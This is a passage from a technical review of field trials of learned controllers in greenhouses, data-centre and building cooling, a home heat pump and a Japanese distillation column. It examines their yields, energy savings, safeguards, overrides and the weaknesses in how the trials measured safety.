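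Luo and colleagues looked for slow sensor drift by comparing sensors that should agree. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be about as warm as the water in the shared pipe downstream, so a growing difference means one thermometer is drifting. Recalibrating that thermometer makes its readings jump suddenly, and a controller that had learned to compensate for the error can then respond incorrectly. Maintenance staff should therefore tell whoever runs the software before recalibrating a sensor or cleaning a heat exchanger.

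The plant itself also drifts. One way to detect this is to keep a running total of the amount by which actual energy use exceeds the prediction:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the day's error and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the error normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 5%, and a fouled boiler adds 5% to energy use. With $k$ at 2.5% and an alarm when $S$ reaches 25%, the alarm sounds after about ten days on average. An alarm that sounds whenever a single day's error exceeds 15% would take about 44 days on average and produce at least as many false alarms.

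If the controller keeps learning, operators also need to monitor its internal values. In Mulayim and colleagues' trial, the model's value for the effect of sunshine drifted until it implied that sun cools the house. The controller still saved energy, so the energy bills would not have revealed the error. A simple range check on that value would have caught it.

The log should record every filter correction, override and backup takeover, along with the weather and the software version. If any of these events becomes more frequent, the owner should return to narrower bounds while someone investigates. A fall in overrides may mean that the controller has improved or that the grower has stopped checking.

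Retraining can correct for drift, but it produces a different controller. Lademann and colleagues note that changes to a plant may require engineers to update the simulator, retrain and search again for good training settings. The owner should treat each retrained version as a new deployment, because the previous version's clean record doesn't apply to it. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so 90 days of operation involved about 90 versions. A clean record across many versions is evidence about the training procedure and its safeguards rather than about the next version.

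Repeating every stage after each retraining would make frequent retraining impossible, so the amount of testing should depend on how much the policy has changed. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded states, including the coldest nights, and compare their choices. If the pipe temperatures they choose never differ by more than 1°C, the standard tests and a few days in shadow mode may be enough. If the new version heats much less on freezing nights, it should go through all the stages again.

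Operators should keep the old policy ready to restore quickly, together with the sensor settings and data-processing code it was trained with. Restoring last month's policy alone won't help if someone has since changed a thermometer's units from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

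## Evidence from greenhouses and farms

Few learned controllers have run a whole crop in a real greenhouse. The best-documented cases are a commercial project in Ontario and two series of trials at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. These cases show that automated control can produce a healthy crop, and sometimes a larger one than growers do. They provide much less evidence about safety, which only one of the trials assessed.

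### Three trials at Great Lakes Greenhouses

Great Lakes Greenhouses, in Leamington, Ontario, is one of North America's largest cucumber growers. It worked with Koidra, a Seattle company that sells greenhouse automation, on a project partly funded by the IESO, which operates Ontario's electricity system. The project aimed to reduce energy use without reducing yield and cost $1,067,400 in total, according to the IESO's *Energy Efficient Autonomous Greenhouse*. The main account of the results is Koidra's own final report, *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025).

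Koidra began with an expert system, a set of hand-written rules based on the decisions of experienced growers and government researchers. It then built a learned controller that first imitated the expert system and later improved through reinforcement learning, using models of the greenhouse and the crop. Tran says imitation was essential because the crop responds so slowly that learning would otherwise have been unstable.

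The learned controller made a daily plan from crop records and the weather forecast, and adjusted the climate setpoints every five minutes. The greenhouse's existing climate computer still moved the vents and valves.

In each trial, growers ran one zone and Koidra's software ran another:

| Trial | Software | Crop | Growers' yield | Software's yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April to October 2022 | Expert system | Eggplant | 17.06 kg/m² | 21.93 kg/m² | +28.5% |
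| 2, July to October 2022 | Learned controller | Mini-cucumber | 13.7 kg/m² | 15.9 kg/m² | +16.1% |
| 3, October 2024 to January 2025 | Learned controller | Mini-cucumber | 8.69 kg/m² | 7.55 kg/m² | −13% |

The largest gain came from hand-written rules, but the first trial used a different crop in an older greenhouse, and no trial compared the rules directly with the learned controller. The results therefore don't show which was better or how much learning added.

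The first two trials had the fairer design because both zones grew the same crop on the same dates with the same lighting. But each trial had only one zone per controller, and Tran reports no trial in which growers ran both zones, which would have shown how much the yields differed under the same control. Some of the 16.1% may therefore be due to differences between the zones.

Earlier reports gave higher figures for the second trial. Snook (2023), in *Driving autonomous greenhouse growth*, quotes Koidra's founder as saying that the cucumber yield rose by 19%, and HortiDaily's *CAN* gives 19.6%. Neither these articles nor the final report explains the difference, but the final report at least shows the two yields used to calculate its figure.

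### Override and limits at Great Lakes

Koidra's plan included manual override, a recommendation mode and live monitoring. According to Snook, growers could switch between manual and autonomous control at any time, and the software began with exactly the settings the grower would have used. A manager at Great Lakes told Snook that growers were sceptical at first and hesitated to give up direct control.

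Koidra also built limits and growers' rules of thumb into the policy to keep the controller's actions within what the crop and equipment could tolerate, even though the controller had little direct information about the plants' state. Tran describes the limits as part of the policy, not as a separate safety filter, so a fault in that software might have disabled both the controller and its limits.

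The first trial exposed two problems. Disconnected sensors reported abnormally low leaf temperatures, so Koidra had to add software to detect and ignore such readings. The expert system also planned the climate around its own lighting schedule, while growers ran the lamps on a different one. Koidra changed the software to detect and adapt to settings that someone else had chosen.

The connection to the greenhouse was another possible weak point. The climate computer had no interface for outside software, so Koidra wrote a program that read numbers from its screen and entered new setpoints automatically. If such a program misreads a digit, the controller may receive a wrong but plausible temperature. Fixed bounds and a second source of readings are especially useful in this kind of setup.

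Tran does not say how often growers overrode the controller, rejected its recommendations or found the greenhouse outside its limits. Some of these data probably exist, because HortiDaily reports that Koidra's software logs every adjustment and who made it. The data would also help in interpreting the yields, because if growers corrected the controller twice a day, for example, the 16.1% gain came from both the growers and the controller.

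Tran concludes that autonomous control can handle climate decisions safely, without harming the crop. The main evidence is that the third crop had no pest or disease outbreak attributable to high humidity, even though the controller kept the vents slightly more closed than the growers did. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one winter crop in one zone, and the report gives no humidity readings.

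### The dispute over the third trial

In the third trial, the software also controlled the lamps for the first time, so this trial was the project's best chance to test whether learned control saves electricity. For business reasons, Great Lakes planted the two zones at different times. The growers' crop ran from 17 October to 16 December 2024, and the learned controller's crop ran from 8 November 2024 to 9 January 2025. The later crop received less than half as much sunlight as the earlier one.

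An independent verifier assessed this trial in a measurement and verification report. The verifier's arguments here come from the rebuttal in Tran's report. The verifier divided each zone's yield by the electricity its lamps used, and the learned controller did badly on that measure. Its lamps delivered 4.4% more light than the growers' lamps, but its yield was 13% lower, so by Tran's figures it produced about 17% less fruit per unit of lamp light.

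Tran objects that this ignores the sun. Dividing yield by all the light each crop received, in moles of photons that plants can use, reverses the result:

| | Growers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 527 mol/m² | 234 mol/m² |
| Lamp light | 324 mol/m² | 338 mol/m² |
| Yield | 8.69 kg/m² | 7.55 kg/m² |
| Yield per mole of all light | 10.2 g | 13.2 g |

Tran is right that the verifier's measure put the later crop at a disadvantage, but the correction assumes that yield is proportional to light. Dutch researchers offer some support for this assumption, citing a rule of thumb that 1% more light gives 1% more yield. By that rule, the growers' crop would have yielded only about 5.8 kg/m² with the light the later crop received. But if extra light brings diminishing returns, the crop that gets less light will look more efficient regardless of who runs the greenhouse.

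Carbon dioxide may also explain part of the difference. During the weeks when both crops were growing, its concentration averaged 681 parts per million in the learned controller's zone and 576 in the growers' zone. Tran attributes the higher concentration to less ventilation but doesn't report how much carbon dioxide each zone used, so some of the extra growth may have come from supplying more of it.

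Tran then uses the 29.4% gain in yield per mole as an estimate of the gain in electricity efficiency. The learned controller ran its lamps for 18.95 hours a day and the growers ran theirs for 18.76, so it did not use less electricity for lighting. Tran's claim is that the controller would have grown more fruit with the same electricity if both crops had received the same sunlight, which the trial didn't test.

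The heating result has a similar weakness. In the overlapping weeks, the learned controller used 85 MWh of heat, 21% less than the growers' 108 MWh, even though its zone was 0.2°C warmer on average. The verifier questioned the comparison because the crops were at different stages. Tran replies that the temperatures were nearly the same, but this doesn't answer the objection. The growers' plants were three weeks older, and larger plants release more water vapour. This cools the air, and the vapour often has to be vented along with warm air. Either better control or younger plants could have reduced the need for heat.

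The verifier also suggested that neither zone had made full use of its lighting. Tran answers that the lamps already ran for 19 hours a day and that sunlight averaged only 3.77 moles per square metre a day. That average matches only the learned controller's crop, since the growers' crop received about 8.8.

The report has other inconsistencies. Its summary gives gains of 31.9% in yield per unit of light and 24.7% in heating, while its tables give 29.4% and 21.1%. According to the text, the second crop started 24 days later and received 54% of the light, but the planting dates are 22 days apart and the table gives 67%. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the results, but they suggest that the tables are more reliable than the summary and that someone other than the vendor should check the calculations.

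Tran also complains that the verifier ignored the first two trials, and this complaint is fair. The second trial is the project's best evidence about the learned controller's effect on yield, but it can't show whether the controller managed electricity well, because growers ran the lamps.

Both sides could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing on the measures before planting. Tran lists this among the project's lessons. The consultancy Dunsky recommends much the same in its *Evaluation of the Grid Innovation Fund (GIF)* (2025), which covers five other projects supported by the same fund.

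### The AGROS cucumber trials

AGROS, a Wageningen project with industry partners, came closer to a fair comparison. *AGROS*, by Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, describes three identical greenhouse compartments of 96 m² each, all planted with cucumbers on 11 January 2023 and harvested until 11 May. The goal in each compartment was to maximise the value of the harvest minus the cost of heating, electricity and carbon dioxide.

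Greenhouse staff ran the first compartment with advice from a group of experts. A "Digital Twin" ran the second. This simulation of the greenhouse and crop compared possible strategies and picked the most profitable. A reinforcement learning controller ran the third, choosing new setpoints every hour. It had trained on more than two million simulations, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Profitable cultivation possible with AI*.

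The learned controller managed the heating, lamps, screens and carbon dioxide, but not irrigation or fruit pruning. For the first three weeks, its compartment copied the growers' settings, and it took over only after the first fruits had set. This was cautious, but it also meant the controller did not run during half of the difficult first six weeks, which Dieleman and colleagues describe as crucial because growers have to respond more actively while the plants develop.

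The growers made the highest profit, followed by the learned controller and then the Digital Twin. The growers also spent the most on energy and carbon dioxide, but their crop more than covered the cost. They harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, against the 94 they had planned. They produced 24.5 grams of fruit per mole of light, compared with 22.2 for the learned controller and 20.1 for the Digital Twin.

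It isn't clear why the growers did better. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues point to temperature in *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, their slides for a talk on the trial. The growers kept the temperature closely matched to the amount of light, while it varied much more from day to day in both automated compartments. The growers could also remove leaves, change heating systems and adjust pruning, so their lead may not come from climate control alone.

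The slides also show how a simulator error can cost money without harming a plant. A mole of lamp light cost 3.3 cents in electricity at off-peak times and 4.4 cents at peak times, and cucumbers sold for about €1.73 a kilogram. The growers assumed that each mole would yield 25 grams of cucumbers, worth 4.3 cents, which would almost cover the cost of lighting at peak times. The learned controller had trained in a simulator with similarly high yields per mole, and like the growers, it ran the lamps for many hours. It actually achieved 22.2 grams per mole, worth about 3.8 cents, so each mole at peak times lost about 0.6 cents.

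The controller could not detect this. It received weather data and indoor climate readings but no information about the crop, an omission Dieleman and colleagues call a major limitation. If the plants had wilted or grown more slowly than the simulator predicted, the controller would not have adjusted.

The final report doesn't give the number of human interventions, but it shows that people remained part of the system. By hand, they measured the crop in the other two compartments and entered drainage data, so that a failed sensor would not disrupt the trial. Guido Jansen, one of the researchers, said that autonomous cultivation "only knows how to deal with known situations" and that a grower is still needed when something unexpected happens.

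A second trial ran from January to May 2026, again with a Digital Twin, a learned controller and a group of growers. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II* reports that the Digital Twin controlled the climate and water effectively and that the growers' production matched their plan. It gives no result for the learned controller. In the next trial, planned for 2027, growers will remain in control and use a Digital Twin for support.

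The growers in the 2026 trial assessed the crop from a dashboard before entering the greenhouse to check their assessments. Project leader Anja Dieleman explains in Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) that any disagreement would help improve the dashboard's measures of the crop. It would also show what a controller relying on the same sensors would miss.

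### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is a competition in which international teams remotely grow crops in greenhouse compartments at Wageningen. In the first edition, in 2018, five teams grew cucumbers for almost four months alongside a compartment run by Dutch growers. One team, Sonoma, made a higher profit than the growers, as Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) report in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*.

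Sonoma's winning strategy was largely hand-written, though people often cite the win as a victory for machine learning. The team had planned to imitate an expert policy and then improve on it through reinforcement learning, but the short competition left no time for continued learning, so it relied on the expert policy. The team succeeded mainly by running the lamps for long hours while keeping temperature and carbon dioxide at suitable levels. Another team, iGrow, used a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and came close to the growers' performance.

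The teams had partial safeguards. Learning algorithms made the routine decisions about climate and irrigation, and "expert agents" corrected extreme ones. Four of the five teams also left decisions such as leaf pruning to expert policies. The judges gave some credit for operating without manual intervention, but Hemming and colleagues don't report how many times people intervened.

The team deep_greens had trouble with its remote connection and gave its plants very little water for several days, and its harvest fell and never caught up. In another compartment, small spots of fungal disease appeared in November, and the team there was advised to lower the humidity. It switched off the misting, opened the vents and set a minimum temperature for the heating pipes, which sharply increased its heat use.

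Later editions of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge moved towards full autonomy. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) covers the second edition, in which teams grew cherry tomatoes. In the third, teams had to grow lettuce with a fully autonomous algorithm, according to Urban Ag News' *Familiar face leads 'Team Koala' to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

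The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, had the clearest rules on intervention. In *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe six algorithms, five from competing teams and one of their own. The teams could not visit the greenhouse. They could adjust their software for the first 12 days after planting, and then the organisers locked them out until harvest. The organisers also blocked outside network traffic so that nobody could secretly change a setting.

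A team that saw a catastrophic failure on the public dashboard could ask for help. The organisers would normally agree only if the whole crop was at risk or if something outside the team's control had affected it. Each intervention carried a penalty of €0.10 per pot.

The organisers allowed three changes:

- The team Trigger had to restart irrigation after its algorithm stopped watering completely. The algorithm decided when to water from the weight of pots on a scale, and became confused when staff changed the number of pots on it.
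- Trigger also brought its harvest forward, because its camera system couldn't judge the colour of the fruit properly.
- The team Tomatonuts moved its harvest by about ten days for fear of whitefly damage, which its algorithm had no data on.

None of the algorithms crashed in over two months. They kept working despite late data and lost connections, partly because of simple precautions such as sending setpoints for several days ahead, which the greenhouse could use if the connection failed.

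This is the best published record of autonomy among these trials, but it is small. One crop in the six compartments needed rescuing from its controller. With so few crops, the true rate of such rescues could be as high as 58% at 95% confidence. The teams kept their algorithms secret, so the results don't show which controllers used learning, or whether those failed more or less often than the others. Staff also still inspected the greenhouse regularly and made repairs.

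The trial also shows that pursuing a goal can cause problems the goal doesn't account for. The winning team, IDEAS, earned almost twice as much as the runner-up, mainly by growing its plants very close together. The plants stretched and tangled so badly that staff struggled to move them, and several compartments had yellowing lower leaves. Neither problem reduced a team's score. A commercial grower who cared about these problems would have to add a penalty or a limit.

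All six algorithms harvested five to 11 days later than the most profitable date. Harvesting at the best time would have raised the winner's profit by 17% and the runner-up's by 50%. The scoring penalised an early harvest more than a late one, so some of the delay may have been deliberate. Ripeness may also have been hard to judge from a camera above the plants.

### Irrigation

The two clearest control failures in the Challenge involved water. Pots and small blocks of rockwool hold little water, so under-watering can harm the crop quickly. A controller that relies only on air measurements may not detect the shortage.

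The learned controllers in the greenhouse trials mostly avoided this risk. In AGROS, the learned controller did not control irrigation. At various stages of the Great Lakes project, Koidra's software was not allowed to control irrigation.

In 2022, Xianzhong Ding and Wan Du described DRLIC, a reinforcement learning system for irrigation that they tested outdoors on six almond trees for 15 days. Before each watering, a model predicts how moist the soil will become. If the proposed amount would leave the soil too wet or too dry, the system uses a more cautious amount. This safety filter depends on the soil model's accuracy. DRLIC used up to 9.5% less water than a common irrigation method. But the trial was too short to show the effect on a harvest, and too small to show much about how the filter would handle a blocked pipe or a faulty sensor in a large orchard.

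Sensor errors are a serious problem for learned controllers in greenhouses. In a separate AGROS trial without a learned controller, Dieleman and colleagues used soil moisture sensors to decide when to water chrysanthemums. The sensors' absolute readings differed so much that the researchers had to rescale them before use. A controller trained on one sensor could therefore water too much or too little after a grower replaced that sensor with another of the same model.

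The same trial shows how an average can hide damage. Giving the plants 25% less water had no significant effect on their overall length or weight. But in one of the two varieties, 54% of stems were heavy enough for the top quality grade, compared with 67% under normal watering. A learned controller rewarded for total weight would receive little penalty for that loss.

### Learned control and MPC

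Researchers have mostly compared learned controllers with MPC, the natural alternative, in simulated greenhouses, and the results favour combining the two. In the simulations by van Laatum and colleagues described earlier, a learned policy with one-hour MPC planning performed much better than the policy alone on unfamiliar days. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) also combines them, for a lettuce crop. Its learned policy proposes limited changes to the previous heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide settings, which builds a rate limit into the policy.

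Simulated comparisons are often easier for a controller than a real greenhouse would be. Liu and colleagues tested their constrained controller for winter lettuce on 40 days of Dutch weather from February and March 2014. They varied the model's parameters by only 2.5%, while the GreenLight-Gym tests used variations of up to 30%. The lettuce controller also receives the crop's dry weight, which growers can't observe directly. In a real greenhouse, a controller that relies on dry weight would have to use an estimate, with errors that the simulation left out.

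A single score can also hide what a controller did to achieve it. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) points out that heating, screens, ventilation and lamps all affect the same climate but fail in different ways, so growers need to know what the controller did as well as how much reward it received. For example, a controller that makes a profit by keeping the air damp may also cause mould.

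The 2023 AGROS trial is the closest thing to a comparison of MPC and a learned controller in a real greenhouse. The trial's Digital Twin used an explicit model to choose its actions, as MPC does, though it wasn't a standard MPC. It often ran the lamps at half power at peak times because full lighting cost too much. It spent the least but still earned less than the learned controller, because its crop produced less fruit per mole of light. Its forecast of about 21 grams per mole was roughly right. The Digital Twin also controlled irrigation and fruit pruning, which the learned controller did not, so the result is weak evidence about whether planning or learning is the better method.

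Wageningen's researchers nevertheless considered the Digital Twin closest to commercial use. Its models can be inspected, and an engineer who finds a wrong assumption can correct it. The researchers describe the learned controller as a "black box" and say that understanding its decisions is a crucial priority. A grower who has to decide in the middle of the night whether a strange setting is a mistake may value being able to inspect the model more than a few per cent of profit.

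### Whether the trials measured safety

Yield is a partial measure of safety. A crop that froze or went without water for a week would not produce a record harvest, so the good results at Great Lakes and Wageningen are evidence that the controllers avoided serious damage. These results also weaken the claim that learned control is too unpredictable for living plants.

Yield doesn't show near misses or rescues. Trigger's compartment finished with a respectable profit even though its algorithm had stopped watering the plants.

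The number of crops is also very small. The Great Lakes trials, the 2023 AGROS trial and the first and fourth Challenges included 16 compartments or zones under some form of automated control, and none lost its entire crop. Even if all 16 had used the same learned controller, the true loss rate could still be as high as 17% per crop at 95% confidence. But they used many different controllers, some not learned, and people intervened in several.

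To assess safety, a trial would need to record events that these reports mostly leave out:

| Record | Why it matters | In these trials |
|---|---|---|
| How long and how far the climate went outside agreed limits | A crop can survive a near miss without losing yield | No counts of violations |
| Every override, with the reason and the likely result of doing nothing | People may be preventing failures | Only the fourth Challenge gives a count |
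| Rejected advice, filter corrections and backup takeovers | An increase can warn of a failure before it happens | No counts |
| Sensor and network faults, and how the controller responded | Normal operation may not test the safeguards | Some descriptions, no counts |
| Disease, poor quality and risks to workers | The reward may omit them | Some notes on disease and quality |

The trial should keep the same records for the growers' zone, because growers make mistakes too. The AGROS experts acknowledged that late pruning had produced some unsaleable fruit. Without those records, a learned controller could be judged unsafe for leaving the safe temperature range for three hours in a season, even if the growers' zone had left it for ten.

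Researchers could begin with the datasets that the Challenge's organisers have published from all four editions, without growing a new crop. The fourth edition recorded climate settings and equipment every five minutes. If growers agreed on a set of limits, researchers could count how often each compartment became too hot, too cold or too humid, and how long it took to recover.

Rare faults need deliberate tests. On a mild day, with a grower present, engineers could disconnect a thermometer, freeze a reading or cut the network, and time how long the controller and its backup take to respond. They could also add pots to a scale or remove them.

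## Evidence from cooling, chemical plants, power and water

Learned controllers have run longer in cooling systems and chemical plants than in greenhouses. Google was using one to cool data centres by 2018, and another has controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. Results also come faster, because operators can read an electricity or steam meter every day but must wait a season for each crop result. But most accounts of these controllers come from the companies that built or bought them.

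### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google introduced a system that advised data-centre operators on cooling. The operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They learned from the system that, for example, spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But they found the manual work too laborious and wanted to know whether the software could act on its own.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled data centre cooling autonomously. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety limits, then sent it from the cloud to the data centre.

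Google built eight safeguards around this controller. Two screened actions before they reached the equipment. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the rest had to pass two checks, one against the operators' list of limits and one by the data centre's own control system. Two more ran continuously, monitoring for broken limits and maintaining communication between the cloud and the site. The other four covered the return to conventional control. If the controller broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and the switch was smooth to avoid sudden changes. The old rules remained available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

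Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. These figures cover only cooling, not the servers' electricity use.

Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. But they compared the controller with past performance, not with the old rules running in the same months, so other changes at the sites may have contributed. Savings also rose over time in DeepMind's later trials, and Luo and colleagues listed extra data, software fixes and more favourable weather as possible causes. Google's account also doesn't include the number of failovers or overrides.

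This may not have been reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed case. Gamble and Gao describe software that predicts outcomes and searches for the best action, which engineers could also do with an ordinary predictive model. The label makes little difference to safety, because a wrong prediction can overheat a server room either way.

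Researchers have since applied many of the methods from earlier sections to data-centre cooling. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites work on offline reinforcement learning, on shields that correct a policy's output, and on controllers that start from imperfect pretrained models. Savings are harder to establish. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that early learned controllers cut cooling costs by a little over 10% compared with manually configured baselines, which may have been easy to beat. It also finds that researchers who report accurate forecasts rarely work out how much energy those forecasts save.

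### The DeepMind and Trane trials

DeepMind and Google next worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to try a similar algorithm in two ordinary facilities. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand for cooling changed more often than in a data centre because it depended on how many people were inside.

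Data were also much scarcer. One record every five minutes gives about 300 a day, or around 10,000 in a month of training data. The facility managers expected the controller to match the existing rules within a few weeks.

At each decision, the controller worked through four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met every limit on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the limited sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
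3. It discarded every combination for which the average predicted reading, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, crossed a limit.
4. It chose among the rest, usually cautiously and sometimes to learn.

For 95% of decisions, the controller added the standard deviation σ to the average predicted energy use μ and took the combination with the lowest total. For the other 5%, it subtracted σ and chose at random, with the odds favouring low totals:

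$$\text{usual score}=\mu+\sigma\qquad\qquad\text{exploration score}=\mu-\sigma$$

Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for one combination, with a standard deviation of 5, and 490 kW for another, with a standard deviation of 20. The usual score adds the standard deviation to the prediction, giving 505 and 510, so the controller prefers the first. The exploration score subtracts it, giving 495 and 470, so the controller is more likely to try the second and find out whether the 490 kW prediction was right.

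This is the same exploration rate as in the example greenhouse, about 14 decisions a day. Exploring this way is much safer than picking settings at random, because every exploratory combination has to pass the filter in step 3. But the filter relies on the networks accurately predicting what the settings do.

Early versions of the model ignored the plant's settings. When engineers changed the number of chillers in the input, the prediction didn't change at all. Yet the plant's records showed that two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling, and less at 800 tons. The engineers wrote unit tests to check that the model reproduced known effects like this one.

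The engineers fixed this by cutting the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and giving each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. The networks then had fewer ways to predict energy use without using the settings. The changes sometimes made predictions on recorded data less accurate, which the engineers accepted in return for more realistic responses.

The networks still hadn't learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use. The engineers then trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, dropping the records made under the old rules, although there were about ten times as many. Luo and colleagues suspect that the pumps' effect couldn't be separated in the old records from everything else that changed at the same time. This supports making small, deliberate changes to a plant's settings before training on its records.

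### Constraints and removal from control

The controller had to keep within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write all their limits down. Some limits were complicated. One water-temperature limit depended on six other values, some of them measurements and others numbers that the managers could change.

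Some limits contradicted each other, so at certain steps no combination of settings satisfied them all. Others were too strict. When the engineers compared the two controllers' choices, they found that the old rule-based controller had several times taken actions that the learned one was forbidden to take, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. Before relaxing a limit, an owner should find out why it exists, because one that protects a machine can also look too strict.

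The engineers also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers ran, leaving the remaining settings to the learned part of the controller. To prevent frequent cycling, chillers could switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required predicting whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

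The old rules controlled each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until the building system's operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules if:

- the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount
- it produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits
- the DeepMind and Google team or Trane became uncomfortable with its recommendations and disabled it.

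Trane then had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume. With this arrangement, a conflict between limits reduced savings but never led to an unchecked action reaching the equipment. Luo and colleagues report that the controller was sometimes "kicked out", which helped them find faulty data, but they don't say how often.

### Savings of 9% and 13%

The two controllers alternated daily in each three-month trial. After adjusting for weather and load, Luo and colleagues estimated energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The baseline was reasonably strong because engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the facilities.

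For one of the trials, the paper reports that the learned controller stayed within its sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both controllers broke some limits that were too tight. This is reassuring for comfort, but an average rate doesn't show how far a reading strayed or for how long, which would matter more to the clinic than to the shops.

Savings were highest in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather, the machines ran close to full capacity, which left the controller few choices. A full year's saving could therefore differ from the three-month figure, especially in a hot climate.

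Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which supplied colder water to the chillers and reduced the power they needed. In the examples that Luo and colleagues show, the old rules kept a constant target for this water temperature, so an engineer could probably have captured some of the benefit by changing one rule. The learned controller had the advantage of adjusting the balance between towers and chillers as conditions changed.

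The controller also learned to correct for a bad sensor. At one site, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but the chillers' thermometers read 2°F higher than the thermometer used to check that limit. The controller learned that a setpoint of 47°F produced water at 45°F. If a technician then corrected the chillers' thermometers, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the model adapted.

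Luo and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards separately, so we don't know which ones mattered. To measure the effect of the unit tests, for instance, they would have needed to run versions with and without them through a wide range of weather, and the trials were too short. An owner who copies only part of the system therefore can't assume it will perform as well.

All the authors worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, but they describe their difficulties in unusual detail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

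### An occupied house in Indiana

Very few reinforcement learning controllers have run in homes. When Mulayim and colleagues tested one against model predictive control (MPC) in Indiana, they found only four earlier peer-reviewed trials in residential buildings. Those trials totaled 43 days, and three of them lasted five days or less.

Both controllers used the same simple model of how the house gains and loses heat, planned 24 hours ahead, and sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The thermostat still ran the heat pump, and the trial had a 17°C floor, one degree below the occupants' night-time target.

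The controllers differed mainly in how they obtained the model's parameters. For MPC, engineers estimated them in several steps from selected data and then left them fixed. The learned controller estimated them all together by imitating the house's past operation, and updated them each midnight. Earlier work had found that training such a controller only to predict temperature, rather than also to match past actions, made its predictions more accurate but its control worse, a trade-off much like the one in the Trane trials.

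The trial found no clear difference in energy savings, but occupants complained of discomfort three times under the learned controller. The complaints were probably due in part to how each controller weighed comfort against cost. Every 12 hours, MPC searched for the lowest discomfort penalty that would keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%. That search was impractical in the learned controller, so engineers used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour, tuned by hand in simulation. The learned controller gradually put more weight on comfort during the month, but not quickly enough to prevent two complaints around the midpoint.

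Both controllers aimed for 18°C between midnight and 6:00 and 20°C for the rest of the day, whereas the baseline held a constant setpoint. An ordinary programmable thermostat with the same schedule might have achieved part of their energy savings, although warming the house each morning could have triggered the less efficient electric backup heater. The learned controller also kept the house cooler than MPC did, so some of its saving came from making the occupants less comfortable.

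Learning wasn't worthwhile for this one house, because it would save an estimated three days of engineering compared with MPC and it made the occupants less comfortable. A company with 1,000 similar houses would save about 3,000 working days, which could justify the work of properly solving the comfort problem first.

Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of model predictive control cut energy use by over 50% and reinforcement learning cut it by 48%. Controllers there often failed because of communication errors between software systems, not because of the algorithms. A backup that takes over when the connection drops may therefore prevent more failures than a better learning algorithm would.

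### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest record of learned control comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Earlier attempts to automate this with conventional methods had failed.

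The automation company Yokogawa developed the learned controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It sets the two valves directly, whereas the supervisory controllers in the cooling trials mostly chose setpoints for other equipment to follow.

ENEOS and Yokogawa handed over control in stages, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. Engineers then reviewed the controller's behaviour and had it trained further if they couldn't explain an action or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. This was probably easier to tolerate than the advisory stage at Google, because the operators were already adjusting these valves about 96 times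 a day.

The controller ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without anyone taking over manually, and the column made no product outside its specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, through changes of about 40°C in outdoor temperature. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller. An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without any problems caused by the model.

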